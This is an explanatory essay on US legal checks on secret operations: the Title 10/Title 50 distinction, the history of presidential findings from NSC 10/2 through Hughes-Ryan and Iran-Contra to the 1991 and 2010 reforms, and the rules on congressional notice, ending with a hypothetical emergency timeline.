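# Title 10, Title 50 and Presidential Findings: How US Law Checks Secret Operations, and Whether the Model Fits Internal AI Deployment

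## What do "Title 10" and "Title 50" mean?

Title 10 and Title 50 are two parts of the United States Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject. Title 10 covers the armed forces. Title 50, headed "War and National Defense", covers many subjects, including the intelligence agencies and covert action, which is government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Officials and lawyers also use the two numbers as shorthand for two ways of running a secret operation, each with its own chain of command, form of approval and congressional committees. Covert action requires a finding, which is a written determination by the President, and the executive branch must report it to Congress. Many secret military operations require neither a finding nor advance notice to Congress.

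The shorthand reached a wide audience on 3 May 2011, when Leon Panetta, then Director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gave a television interview about the Navy SEAL raid that had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan the day before. In the transcript, PBS NewsHour's *CIA Chief Panetta*, he called the raid a "title 50" operation. He said he commanded it because the President had decided to act covertly and had directed him to carry it out. He added that "the real commander" was Admiral William McRaven, the head of Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the military headquarters to which the SEALs belonged.

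The law professor Chesney (2012) begins *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* with this interview and supposes that it confused at least some viewers. Military personnel had carried out the raid and military officers seemed to have directed it throughout, yet the head of a civilian agency claimed command by citing a title of the US Code. The label was not a slip of the tongue, because Panetta used it again a year later as Secretary of Defense, in an interview that appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Secretary Panetta Media Availabilities on the One Year Anniversary* (2012).

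### What the labels stand for

"Title 10 authority" and "Title 50 authority" can refer to several things. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, lists them: how the executive branch makes the decision, which committees oversee it, who is in the chain of command, what the law authorizes, whose budget pays, and what the law forbids. Panetta was talking about the chain of command. The President's order went through the CIA, and the SEALs were in effect working for it.

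Such loans are lawful in both directions. Wall (2011), a former legal adviser to American special operations forces, argues in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate* that an operation's label refers only to the source of the mission commander's authority. CIA officers can use their own powers to support a military operation, and a military unit can support a CIA operation if its superiors have delegated it the authority to do so.

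The title numbers, taken literally, are a poor guide to the law. Title 10 holds most of the statutes that regulate the armed services, but as Chesney points out, the military's authority to use force generally comes from a specific authorization by Congress or the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, rather than from Title 10. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, Congress's attempt to limit the President's freedom to send troops into hostilities, is in Title 50. Some of this untidiness is historical. The National Security Act of 1947, which reorganized the defense and intelligence establishment, went into Title 50, and Congress moved the provisions on the Department of Defense and the services to Title 10 only in 1956 and 1962.

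Some operations may need both kinds of legal basis. Chesney's example is the CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan, which was both covert action and the sustained killing of an enemy with whom the United States claimed to be at war. The CIA's standing power to act covertly could hardly settle alone whether that use of force was lawful under American law. He thinks the authorization Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 does settle it in this case. He complains that people who argue over which title applies almost never ask whether both do.

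They also do not always agree on what they are arguing about. Wall recounts a law school panel at which three speakers had to explain the two kinds of authority. A retired admiral talked about the line between covert and overt action and how the public sees people in uniform. A former CIA lawyer talked about the division of roles between soldiers and spies, and a former Justice Department lawyer talked about confusion among military lawyers who advise special operations units.

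Wall begins with the Secretary of Defense, who has powers under both titles. Title 10 gives him "authority, direction and control" over the whole department. Title 50 confirms his control over the intelligence agencies inside it, and a presidential order, Executive Order 12333, directs him to collect intelligence for both his department and the wider government. Someone under his command may therefore exercise both kinds of authority at once. Wall concludes that the titles are "mutually-reinforcing", and that Congress distinguished activities by who directs, controls and pays for them, regardless of what they are called.

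Wall then argues that most of the Title 10/Title 50 debate is a quarrel among congressional committees over jurisdiction. Chesney takes the labels more seriously, because the rules on presidential approval and notice to Congress depend on telling intelligence collection, covert action and military activity apart, and officials were finding that harder to do. The two largely answer different questions. Wall shows convincingly that the Secretary of Defense has the legal power to run operations that look like the CIA's, but that does not settle who should have to approve such operations or which members of Congress should be told about them.

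### The agencies and the committees

Four organizations come up throughout this subject. The CIA, which Congress created in 1947, is a civilian agency that gathers intelligence abroad, mainly from human sources, analyses it, and carries out covert action. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of the Central Intelligence Agency* section, the CIA's director reports to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies as a group. The Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), part of U.S. Special Operations Command, controls the most sensitive special operations units, including Delta Force and SEAL Team Six. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and other signals. It is part of the Department of Defense but has a large civilian staff and can act under intelligence authorities. U.S. Cyber Command directs military operations in computer networks.

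Cyber Command and the NSA show that institutions do not divide neatly along the line between the titles. When Chesney wrote in 2012, the two shared a base at Fort Meade, some of their personnel and a single head, General Keith Alexander. Many of the shared staff were trained to keep their work for one organization distinct from their work for the other, even though the two might look identical.

Congress divides oversight between its intelligence and defense committees. The intelligence committees are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1977. The defense committees are the armed services committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees of both chambers. For the most sensitive covert actions, the President may inform only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders of both chambers and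 the chairs and ranking members of the intelligence committees.

Congressional oversight is not cleanly divided either. Some members sit on both kinds of committee. According to Wall, the House intelligence committee's remit extends to the military's tactical intelligence, while the Senate committee's is narrower. Most intelligence funding is in a classified part of the annual defense appropriations bill, so members who specialize in the defense budget have much of the financial control over agencies that the intelligence committees oversee.

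### Covert action and clandestine operations

The legal definition of covert action dates from 1991 and is in section 3093(e) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, under the heading *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. It defines covert action as activity of the United States government "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". An activity must meet every part of this definition. Because the definition depends on whether the government intended to hide its role, an activity that is later reported in the press still counts as covert action.

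Congress then listed four groups of activities that fall outside the definition:

- activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, together with traditional counterintelligence, traditional measures to protect the security of government programs, and administrative activities;
- traditional diplomatic or military activities, and routine support to them;
- traditional law enforcement by American law enforcement agencies, and routine support to it;
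- routine support to the other overt activities of American agencies abroad.

The exception for traditional military activities causes most of the problems because it can cover operations that the government does not intend to admit sponsoring.

The definition of covert action does not mention the CIA. Any department could in principle conduct a covert action, and the President's finding must name each agency that takes a significant part. The CIA's special position comes from Executive Order 12333, which bars other agencies from conducting covert action unless the President determines that another agency is more likely to achieve a particular objective. The order also makes an exception for the armed forces in a declared war or during a period covered by a presidential report under the War Powers Resolution.

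In everyday speech "covert" and "clandestine" both mean secret, but DeVine separates them by what the government conceals. It hides the operation itself in a clandestine operation, while in a covert one it hides its sponsorship, or at least makes it plausibly deniable, though the effects may be visible to anyone. The CIA's part in the 1953 coup in Iran is a standard example of covert action, although it came long before the statute. The government's fall was public, but the CIA's role in it was secret. A CIA officer who recruits a foreign official as a source is working clandestinely, and if the recruitment goes well, nobody outside the agency knows that anything has happened.

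The difference has legal consequences. Recruiting a source to acquire intelligence falls under the first exception, so it needs no finding, though the agencies must still keep the intelligence committees informed of their activities. Military units also work clandestinely, for instance when they watch a site in hostile territory before a raid. An operation can be both clandestine and covert if the government hopes nobody will notice it and does not intend to acknowledge its role if someone does.

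### Where the CIA's covert power came from

The National Security Act, which created the CIA, did not mention covert action. Most of the five tasks it gave the agency concerned collecting and analysing intelligence, but the last was an open-ended instruction to perform "such other functions and duties" related to intelligence as the National Security Council might direct. The Council brings together the President and his senior officials to deal with foreign and defense policy. The clause remains in the U.S. Code, though the President or the Director of National Intelligence now gives the direction. Lawyers still call it the "fifth function", and every administration since Harry Truman's has interpreted it as authorizing covert action.

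The agency's own lawyer at first disagreed with that reading. *Psychological and Political Warfare*, the official collection of documents from the period in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists a memorandum of 25 September 1947 from the CIA's General Counsel, Lawrence Houston, to its Director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter. According to a summary by State Department historians, Houston concluded that Congress had not intended the CIA to conduct such operations, and that the agency would first need authorization and funds from Congress. He thought this applied even to cooperation with resistance movements in Western Europe.

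The National Security Council went ahead within three months, and it gave the job to the CIA partly because others did not want it. In November 1947 the heads of the military services proposed that the State Department run a program of covert propaganda. When the Council took up the idea, Secretary of State George Marshall was reluctant and asked whether it would clash with his policy of telling only the truth on the Voice of America, the government's broadcaster to foreign audiences. The civilian secretaries of the three services did not think the military should be involved. On 17 December, in a paper known as NSC 4-A, the Council directed the CIA to conduct covert psychological operations against Soviet activities.

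A wider directive, NSC 10/2, followed in June 1948 and set up an office inside the CIA for covert operations. In the months between the two directives, the State Department's planners wanted control over the work, and an exasperated Hillenkoetter at one point suggested that State should run it with no connection to the CIA. Two weeks before the Council approved NSC 10/2, some participants in its meetings still doubted that the CIA had legal authority for covert operations.

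The doubts faded with practice. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975, found that from 1955 the basic authority for covert operations was another Council directive, NSC 5412/2. By 1962 the CIA's General Counsel held that the agency's activities were "not inhibited by any limitations" beyond the broad ones in that directive. A legal memorandum, *Constitutional and Legal Basis for So-Called Covert Activities* (1962), relied on the Council's express directive and on Congress's repeated votes to fund the work.

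The appropriations are weak evidence of what Congress meant to allow, because until the 1970s legislators rarely asked what the money paid for. DeVine borrows the phrase "benign neglect" to describe their light supervision of intelligence in that period. Chesney nevertheless considers the question settled, because Congress went along for decades and then passed statutes that assume the CIA conducts covert action. One of them, the 1991 law, requires employees of other agencies who take part in a covert action to follow either the CIA's rules or their own agency's written rules.

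### Who commands, who approves, who hears of it

The table below shows the usual pattern for a military operation and for a covert action, drawing on the U.S. Code, Wall and DeVine. An execute order, in the middle row, authorizes a military operation and sets out who may approve what.

| | Title 10: military operation | Title 50: covert action |
|---|---|---|
| Who commands | A military commander, under the Secretary of Defense and the President | Normally the Director of the CIA, at the President's direction |
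| Who approves | The President or the Secretary of Defense, through an execute order that may leave some decisions to commanders | The President, in a written finding |
| Whom the executive branch informs | The defense committees, generally after the operation has begun | The intelligence committees, generally before the action begins; in extraordinary circumstances only the Gang of Eight |

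## Why must the President sign for a covert action?

The CIA carried out covert actions for a quarter of a century before any statute required the President to approve one. In that period the government planned secret operations so that it could deny them, and officials also came to obscure who had given the orders. Congress first required a presidential decision in 1974, but it did not require that decision in writing until 1991, after the Reagan administration had shown how loose the older law was.

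### Operations the government could disclaim

NSC 10/2, the June 1948 directive that set up the CIA's office for covert operations, also defined them. The historian Prados remarks in *Covert Operations* that many concepts in foreign affairs have no such official definition. Under the text quoted in Today in CLH's *1948 June 18*, planners had to hide American responsibility from "unauthorized persons", and the government had to be able to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" for an operation if it was uncovered. The Eisenhower administration kept the rule in its December 1955 directive, NSC 5412/2, which is reprinted in Teaching American History's *National Security Council Directive, NSC 5412/2, Covert Operations*.

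The condition about disclaiming responsibility applied when secrecy had failed. A coup or a sabotage campaign is hard to hide, and the target will often guess who is behind it. Without proof, however, Washington can keep denying involvement, and the other government can pretend to believe the denial if it would rather not retaliate. This is plausible deniability, and in 1948 it was meant to protect the United States as a country.

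Not having to approve operations himself could also protect the President. In the early years, according to the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, only the President and the Director of Central Intelligence could order, approve or stop an operation, and everybody else advised. Eisenhower began to narrow the CIA's latitude in 1954, and a small committee of the National Security Council took over approval and review. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes this committee as the final authority unless a President chose to involve himself, as Kennedy did over Cuba and Nixon over Chile. An operation could therefore have the government's full approval without any record of a presidential decision.

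The consequences became public in November 1975, when the Church Committee issued an interim report on plots to kill foreign leaders. One chapter, *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, treats concealment for the sake of denial as inherent to covert action. The committee established that American officials had instigated plots against Fidel Castro in Cuba and Patrice Lumumba in the Congo, but it could not establish that any President had ordered them. It thought the evidence was strong enough to reasonably infer that Eisenhower had authorized the Lumumba plot, but made no finding because other testimony contradicted this. Officials had discussed the plots in euphemisms, and senior officials remembered the same meetings differently.

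The committee could not decide between two explanations. Subordinates might have acted without clear authority from the President. Or a President might have given the order, and the denial might have hidden this even from Senate investigators with access to the files. Either way, a technique meant to mislead foreign governments had also prevented Americans from determining who was responsible.

### Chile and the Hughes-Ryan Amendment

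Congress had changed the law almost a year before that report. In September 1974, a month after Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate, the press reported that his administration had directed the CIA to spend millions of dollars against Salvador Allende, a socialist who became president of Chile and died in a military coup in 1973. Chesney credits the disclosure to Representative Michael Harrington and regards it as the tipping point. *Covert Action*, a Congressional Research Service report (Cumming, 2006), gives more weight to revelations about covert military operations in Southeast Asia. Both mattered, but the new President, Gerald Ford, had to answer for Chile.

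A reporter asked Ford on 16 September whether his administration's policy was to destabilize democratic governments. The CIA's *Covert Action Reporting to the Congress*, a file on the legislation that followed, includes his reply. Ford denied that the United States took part in the coup and defended the spending as help for opposition newspapers and parties that Allende was trying to destroy. He added that the 40 Committee, the latest name for the Council's approval committee, reviewed every covert operation, but he did not say that the President approved them.

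On 1 October 1974, Senator Harold Hughes of Iowa proposed an amendment to a foreign aid bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3394* (1974). His first draft would have barred any agency from spending money on "covert action operations" unless the President found the operation "vital to the defense of the United States" and sent Congress a detailed description. Representative Leo Ryan of California sponsored a similar measure in the House.

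The CIA commented on the two drafts in a letter of 14 November to the White House budget office. It preferred Ryan's phrase "operations in foreign countries" because it did not want a United States statute to admit that covert action existed. It objected to Hughes's test because a strict reader might take "vital to the defense" to require a threat to American territory, and it asked for "important to the national security" instead. It also wanted reports to go only to the committees that already oversaw it. The CIA made clear that these comments did not amount to support for the measure. It thought the measure could intrude on powers that the President did not share with Congress, even when he used the CIA to exercise them in secret.

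The CIA got most of the wording it wanted, except on the committees. The final law, known as the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, prohibited spending by or on behalf of the CIA on operations in foreign countries, "other than activities intended solely for obtaining necessary intelligence", unless the President found that "each such operation" was important to national security and reported its description and scope, "in a timely fashion", to the appropriate committees of Congress (CIA, 1974, copied from the Congressional Record of 17 December). It exempted declared wars and military operations under the War Powers Resolution. The Senate had voted to include every other agency, but the final law covered only the CIA, an omission that mattered a decade later.

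Congress attached its condition to funding, which avoided an argument about whether the President had a constitutional power to act covertly. Whatever power he claimed, the CIA could not spend money on an operation until he had made his decision.

### Did the 1974 law require writing?

Hughes-Ryan does not require a written finding, although Chesney describes it as forbidding covert action without one. In the statute, the President "finds" and "reports". The text does not contain the words "written" or "signed", or use "finding" as the name of a document. The version the Senate passed on 4 December would have required the President to send Congress a report of "his finding" and a description of the operation. The conferees who reconciled the two bills chose the House's wording, which entitled Congress to learn about the operation but not to receive any document recording the President's decision.

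Other accounts agree with the text. Cumming lists writing among the requirements that Congress first imposed in 1991, and Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* also includes written findings among the 1991 law's changes. Chesney may have been describing practice, since Presidents did sign documents headed "Finding" under the 1974 law. But a President who approved an operation orally could still argue that he had complied with that law.

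Chesney is more persuasive about why a personal decision matters at all. He points out that the test itself was too vague to stop anything, because any serious proposal for a covert action would look "important to the national security" to the people proposing it. The constraint came from making the President decide. He could no longer deny knowing about an operation that went wrong, so he had a selfish reason to ask hard questions beforehand. Chesney adds that risky proposals did not typically start with the CIA. Under the old system, a White House that wanted something reckless could ask for it quietly and let the agency take the blame.

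The CIA disliked how many members of Congress could learn of the President's decision once he had a duty to notify them. On 18 December Colby (1974), the agency's director, wrote to Ford that the bill would send reports to six committees, covering armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs in each chamber. The House allowed all its members to see committee records, and Colby blamed that rule for the leak of his own testimony on Chile. He enclosed a statement for Ford to issue when signing the bill, which asked Congress to protect the information. It also had Ford declare that such activities must be "rigidly controlled and I am exerting that control", whereas three months earlier he had pointed to a committee.

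Ford signed the bill on 30 December 1974. Soon afterward, reports to Congress under the new notice requirement led it to cut off funding for a CIA program in Angola.

The six committees kept their role until October 1980, when the Intelligence Oversight Act replaced them with the two intelligence committees. The Act amended Hughes-Ryan but did not repeal it, although Cumming writes that it did. Justia's *22 U.S.C. § 2422* (2019) dates the repeal to August 1991. The CIA's *Foreign Relations*, a marked-up copy of the amended statutes, shows that the President still had to make a finding. Every operation that needed one now counted as a "significant anticipated intelligence activity", which the agencies had to report to the committees in advance, though they did not need the committees' approval. The Act also introduced the option of telling only the Gang of Eight.

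The Act also required the President to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" of any operation for which he had given no prior notice, and to explain the delay. The drafters seem to have meant this as a safeguard, but it implied that a President could sometimes begin an operation before telling anyone in Congress, and they did not define "timely".

### Iran-Contra

The Reagan administration used nearly every one of these gaps in a single affair. In 1985 and 1986 it secretly sold missiles to Iran, which it publicly condemned as a sponsor of terrorism. Reagan hoped that Iran would secure the release of Americans held hostage by militants in Lebanon. Officials used some of the proceeds to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had cut off military aid to them in 1984.

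The sales began through Israel, which sent American-made anti-tank missiles to Iran in August and September 1985. There was no finding, and nobody recorded whether Reagan had approved the first shipment in advance. He later told the board he appointed to review the affair that he had approved it, then that he had not, and finally that he could not remember.

The CIA became directly involved in November, when Israel was trying to deliver 18 Hawk anti-aircraft missiles and had trouble arranging transport. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North of the National Security Council staff asked the CIA for help, and a CIA-owned airline flew the missiles to Tehran. The CIA had spent money on a foreign operation that had nothing to do with collecting intelligence, and Reagan had made no finding. When the agency's deputy director, John McMahon, learned of the flight, he insisted on a finding before the CIA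 did anything further.

The CIA's general counsel drafted a Finding, and Reagan signed it in early December. It was meant to cover an operation that had already happened, and one sentence ratified everything American officials had done up to then. It plainly described the arrangement as arms in return for hostages. It also instructed the CIA's director, William Casey, not to inform Congress.

On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed a different finding, which Cumming describes as authorizing the secret transfer of certain missiles to Iran. The United States now sold missiles from its own stocks, which the CIA bought from the Army and passed on through private middlemen. The secretaries of state and defense had both opposed the sales. Reagan again ordered Casey to withhold the finding from Congress, even from the Gang of Eight.

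In 1984, after the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbors, Casey and the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee signed an informal agreement on how he would report covert actions. In a 1986 addition, Casey promised to notify the committee whenever an operation would supply "significant military equipment" for the first time, even if it needed no new presidential approval. According to Cumming, they reportedly agreed to this addition several months after Reagan had signed the January finding, so Casey made the promise while he was concealing an arms delivery.

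Congress learned of the sales from *Ash-Shiraa*, a Beirut weekly, which reported on 3 November 1986 that Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, had secretly visited Tehran. Nearly ten months had passed since the January finding. In December, the Justice Department argued that "timely" notice left the timing almost entirely to the President.

As officials began to reconstruct the events in late November, McFarlane's successor, Admiral John Poindexter, tore up the signed December finding. He told Congress the following summer that he had wanted to spare Reagan political embarrassment. Investigators learned its contents from a draft the CIA had kept.

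Poindexter also testified that he had approved the use of the Iranian money for the Contras himself and had deliberately not asked Reagan, so that the President could truthfully deny knowing about it. Twelve years after Hughes-Ryan, Reagan's closest adviser on security still saw keeping the President ignorant as part of his job, as an official might have in the 1950s.

### What Congress changed in 1991

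Reagan responded first, with a 1987 directive, NSDD 286, that required written findings and prohibited retroactive ones. Its weakness, Cumming notes, is that the executive branch can change or revoke such directives without asking Congress. In 1988 the Senate passed a bill requiring notice within 48 hours of the start of any operation the President had not reported beforehand, but the House never voted on it. Congress passed a broader bill in 1990, but President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it. He objected to language in the accompanying report that defined timely notice as notice "within a few days", and to a provision that treated an American request for a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action as itself a covert action. The following year Congress dropped the provision on requests and softened the language on timing, and Bush signed the bill.

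Most of the 1991 requirements correspond to a failure six years earlier. Findings must be in writing, so a President can no longer rely on an oral approval that he may later forget. They may not authorize activities that have already taken place, as the December finding did. They must name the agencies taking part. The ban on spending without a signed finding now covers every department, agency and entity of the executive branch, so the White House cannot avoid the law by running an operation through the National Security Council's staff instead of the CIA.

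The chairmen of the intelligence committees must receive a copy of the signed finding, so a copy would survive if an adviser destroyed the original. This requirement applies even if the President limits notice to the Gang of Eight. The President also may not use a finding to authorize a breach of any statute, a rule that addresses officials' attempts to get around the cutoff of military aid to the Contras.

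The rule on third parties only partly fixes the failure it was meant to address. Under OpenJurist's *50 USC 413b*, a finding must specify whether the government expects to use outsiders to fund the action, take a significant part in it or carry it out on behalf of the United States. That covers the private middlemen of 1986, and it would cover Israel if Israel was acting for Washington, but Israel also had its own reasons for selling to Iran. The bill that Bush rejected would have covered cases where an American official merely asks a friendly government to act in its own name. Under the 1991 law, the administration can argue that no American covert action has taken place in such cases.

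Congress left the timing of notice least settled. Bush noted with satisfaction that the provision on timely notice did not substantively change existing law, and a President who wanted to delay as long as Reagan did could still dispute what "timely" requires.

### Does signing deter?

The argument for requiring a signature is that a President will be more careful about a decision he cannot disown. This argument is hard to test because the operations Presidents declined to sign for are also secret, so nobody outside the government can count them. Iran-Contra is the best-documented case, and the evidence from it is mixed.

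The duty to sign did not deter Reagan, who badly wanted the hostages back and did not expect anyone to see the paper. He signed twice, the second time against the advice of two senior cabinet members. But McMahon would not let the CIA continue without a finding, which suggests that the requirement affects the people who need the signature more than the President who gives it. Officials who may have to explain themselves to investigators want proof that the President told them to act. Still, Poindexter would hardly have destroyed the December finding if a President's signature on an arms-for-hostages deal could do no harm.

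Both findings also show how much the signature's effect depends on notice to Congress. A finding kept in a White House safe can establish responsibility years later, if it survives, but it can do little to make a President hesitate when he decides. The 1991 law's requirement that the committee chairmen receive a copy may therefore matter more than its requirement of a signature. The signature is also a weaker deterrent when a President expects the operation to succeed, because he then has little reason to fear having his name on it. Barack Obama, for example, announced the bin Laden raid himself on the night it happened.

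A more serious difficulty is that some findings cover a whole region or type of activity, so the President signs once and other people choose the individual operations. These are often called general or omnibus findings. The 1974 law required a finding for "each such operation", but Narco News' *Finding Pursuant to Section 662 of The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961* reproduces one whose entire entry under "Scope" is "Central America". Its purpose was to support and conduct paramilitary operations, and a censor has blacked out some of the details. The copy is undated, but it cites both the 1974 finding clause and the notice provisions that Congress amended in 1980, so it belongs to the decade before the 1991 law.

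The 1991 definition of covert action makes such findings easier to defend because it refers to "an activity or activities". One check on them is that the executive branch must tell the intelligence committees about significant changes to a covert action. Casey's 1986 promise on military equipment was an earlier attempt at such a check. However, officials have to decide which changes are significant, and the rule is of little use when the original finding was so broad that hardly any change would depart from it.

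The problem became acute after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *An Overt Turn on Covert Action* (2009), Radsan, who was an assistant general counsel at the CIA from 2002 to 2004, cites a description of George W. Bush's order against al Qaeda as the most comprehensive plan for covert action since the Cold War. He asks whether a President could designate fifty members of the group for capture or death and leave the CIA to pursue "similarly situated persons", or whether the agency's director would have to come back to get each new name approved. Some delegation is unavoidable, as Radsan says, unless the President intends to do everything himself, including approving every payment to a foreign newspaper.

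Killing a particular person is a different kind of decision, because the President may not be the one who chooses the target. In November 2002 a missile from a Predator drone destroyed a car in the Yemeni desert and killed six people, including Senyan al-Harthi, whom Radsan identifies as the leader of an al Qaeda group. If Bush had put al-Harthi's name on a list, the decision to kill him was the President's. If Bush had only described the kind of person the CIA could kill, someone else decided that al-Harthi fitted the description, and Bush's signature on the finding would not show who that was.

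## What must a finding say, and whom must the President tell?

Section 3093 of Title 50 sets out the current rules on findings. Subsection (a) lists what a finding must contain, and subsections (b) to (d) cover what the executive branch must tell Congress and when. Congress wrote most of this text in 1991 and has added to it since, mainly in 2010.

### What the President must decide and write down

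Before authorizing a covert action, the President must determine that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives of the United States and important to national security. The first test is harder to meet with a stock phrase, because someone has to be able to say which policy the operation serves. But the objective need not be public, and only the President judges whether the operation is necessary to support it.

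The President must set out this determination in a finding that meets five conditions in the U.S. Code. The first is that it must be in writing. If the country has to act immediately and there is no time to prepare a finding, the President may decide first, but someone must record the decision in writing at the time. The written finding must follow as soon as possible, and no more than 48 hours after the decision. The 48-hour limit is not a deadline for telling Congress.

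A finding also may not approve a covert action, or any aspect of one, that has already taken place. The only exception is the emergency rule, under which a finding can approve actions taken up to 48 hours earlier.

The finding must name the agencies that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it. It must also state whether a third party will take part, but it need not identify that party. When Bush (1990) refused to sign the earlier version of the bill, he said he had already directed that notices to Congress indicate whether a foreign government would participate significantly, but he did not commit to naming the government.

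Finally, a finding may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. The clause does not mention treaties, international law or the law of the country where the action takes place. Covert action often breaks local law, for instance by smuggling weapons or bribing officials, and this clause does not prevent it. Subsection (f) separately bars covert action intended to influence American politics.

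### Telling the intelligence committees

Subsection (b) requires the Director of National Intelligence, and the head of every agency involved, to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of covert actions, including significant failures. They must also hand over any material on covert action that either committee requests for its work. Since 2010 that material has expressly included the legal basis for the operation. But officials may have "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". An agency can use these words to withhold details from committees that already know about the operation.

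The President has a stricter duty to ensure that the committees receive a written report of each finding as soon as possible after he approves it and before the action begins. Each chairman also gets a copy of the signed finding, but the senior minority member has no right to one, which may matter when the chairman belongs to the President's party.

For ordinary intelligence gathering, the President does not have to make a determination or sign anything. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, agency heads report significant planned activities with a concise statement of the facts and an explanation of why they matter.

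### When only eight members hear

The President can restrict notice to the Gang of Eight if he determines that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". He may add other congressional leaders. U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991), the conference report on the final text, explains that this option is meant for actions so sensitive or dangerous that as few people as possible should know of them. The conferees also expected the President to limit knowledge within the executive branch to a similar degree. That was a sensible test of good faith, since a President who has briefed dozens of officials can hardly argue that a few more members of Congress are too many. But the expectation appears only in the report, not in the statute.

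Gang of Eight notice changes who hears of a finding, but the better reading is that it does not change when they hear. DeVine describes the duty to inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" as following a Gang of Eight notice. In the statute, that duty applies when the President has reported the finding to neither the committees nor the eight, and he must then explain to the full committees why he gave no prior notice. Notice to the eight is therefore an alternative form of prior notice.

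Since 2010 the law has required the President, when he gives a restricted finding to the eight, to notify all the other members of the committees that he has done so. He must also give them a general description of the finding, consistent with his reasons for not yet informing them fully. The law sets no deadline for this description, and one as vague as "an operation in the Middle East" might be enough. The President must also record which members received the finding and on what date, which makes it harder for either side to dispute later whether a briefing happened.

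The other main addition of 2010 is the 180-day rule. When the President limits access to a finding, he must give his reasons in writing. Within 180 days of doing so, he must either give all members of the committees access or send the eight a new statement that continued restriction is essential. He can renew the restriction this way indefinitely, and the excluded members have no opportunity to contest it because they don't receive the statement. The rule may mainly affect White House lawyers, who have to justify the secrecy in writing twice a year instead of letting an old restriction continue by default.

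Members who receive restricted notice have complained about how little they can do with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* quotes Representative Jane Harman, who objected in 2006 that they could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. It adds that these restrictions seem to be more convention than binding rule. The House considered an amendment to revise them but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013), accepted the Senate's proposals, which became the 2010 changes.

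A smaller group, the "Gang of Four", includes only the heads and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. The executive branch briefs them on sensitive intelligence activities that are not covert action, mostly collection programs. No statute provides for these briefings, but the committees have reportedly accepted them as a custom.

### When the plan changes

Subsection (d) is the law's main answer to findings broad enough to cover a whole region or a long campaign. The President must ensure that Congress receives written notice of any significant change in a covert action he has already approved, and of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. The same rules on timing and restricted access apply. Before 2010 the statute did not explain what made an undertaking significant. Now the President has to consider whether the activity:

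- involves a significant risk of loss of life;
- requires an expansion of existing authorities, including those for research, development or operations;
- costs significant funds or other resources;
- requires notice under section 3094, which covers intelligence spending;
- creates a significant risk of disclosing intelligence sources or methods;
- carries a reasonably foreseeable risk of serious damage to American diplomatic relations if someone disclosed it without authorization.

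The President must consider these factors, but none of them triggers the duty automatically. He could conclude that a risky operation was still a routine part of a program the committees already knew about. The committees can still use the factors to ask why a strike that was likely to kill people did not count as significant.

If an existing finding covers the undertaking, subsection (d) requires the President to make sure that Congress is notified, but not to make or sign a new determination. Under today's rules, in a case like the 2002 strike on al-Harthi, the committees could learn about a particular operation without the President having signed an approval of the target.

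Since 2014, subsection (h) has also required the President to have a written plan, for each type of activity in a covert action, for responding to its unauthorized public disclosure. The statute does not require him to send these plans to Congress.

### No finding, no money

Section 3094(c) bars spending money on a covert action, or directing anyone else to spend it, until the President has signed a finding or issued one under the emergency rule. The bar covers money that Congress has appropriated and money "otherwise available" to an agency. An agency therefore cannot avoid it by using donations or the proceeds of a sale, such as the Iranian arms money that officials used for the Contras.

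Once the President has signed the finding, subsection (c) of the funding law no longer prevents spending on the operation, even if nobody in Congress knows about it.

Other parts of section 3094 do require the executive branch to notify Congress. For example, the CIA can use its Reserve for Contingencies for needs that Congress did not specifically fund, but its director must notify the appropriate committees before making money from the reserve available for an intelligence activity. The section also forbids spending on any intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds.

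### An emergency, day by day

Suppose that on the evening of 1 March 2027 soldiers in a friendly country try to overthrow its elected government. The President wants the CIA to supply a secret radio transmitter so that the government can stay on the air, and he wants to keep US help secret. The table shows how the rules would apply if he also wanted to restrict notice.

| Date | What happens | Rule |
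|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027, 9 p.m. (day 0) | The President gives the order orally, and an aide immediately makes a written record of it. The CIA can now spend money on the operation. | 3093(a)(1), 3094(c) |
| 1 March, 10 p.m. | The White House sends the Gang of Eight a written notice and the reasons for restricting it. The CIA then delivers the transmitter. | 3093(c)(2), (c)(5) |
| By 3 March, 9 p.m. (day 2) | The President signs a written finding, and the two committee chairmen receive copies. | 3093(a)(1), (c)(4) |
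| Soon afterward | The other committee members learn that a restricted finding exists and receive a general description. The law sets no date for this. | 3093(g) |
| By 28 August (day 180) | The President gives all committee members access to the finding or sends the eight a new statement of reasons. | 3093(c)(5) |
| 11 October (day 224) | The CIA proposes to arm the people guarding the transmitter. The President notifies Congress in writing before the weapons go out. | 3093(d) |

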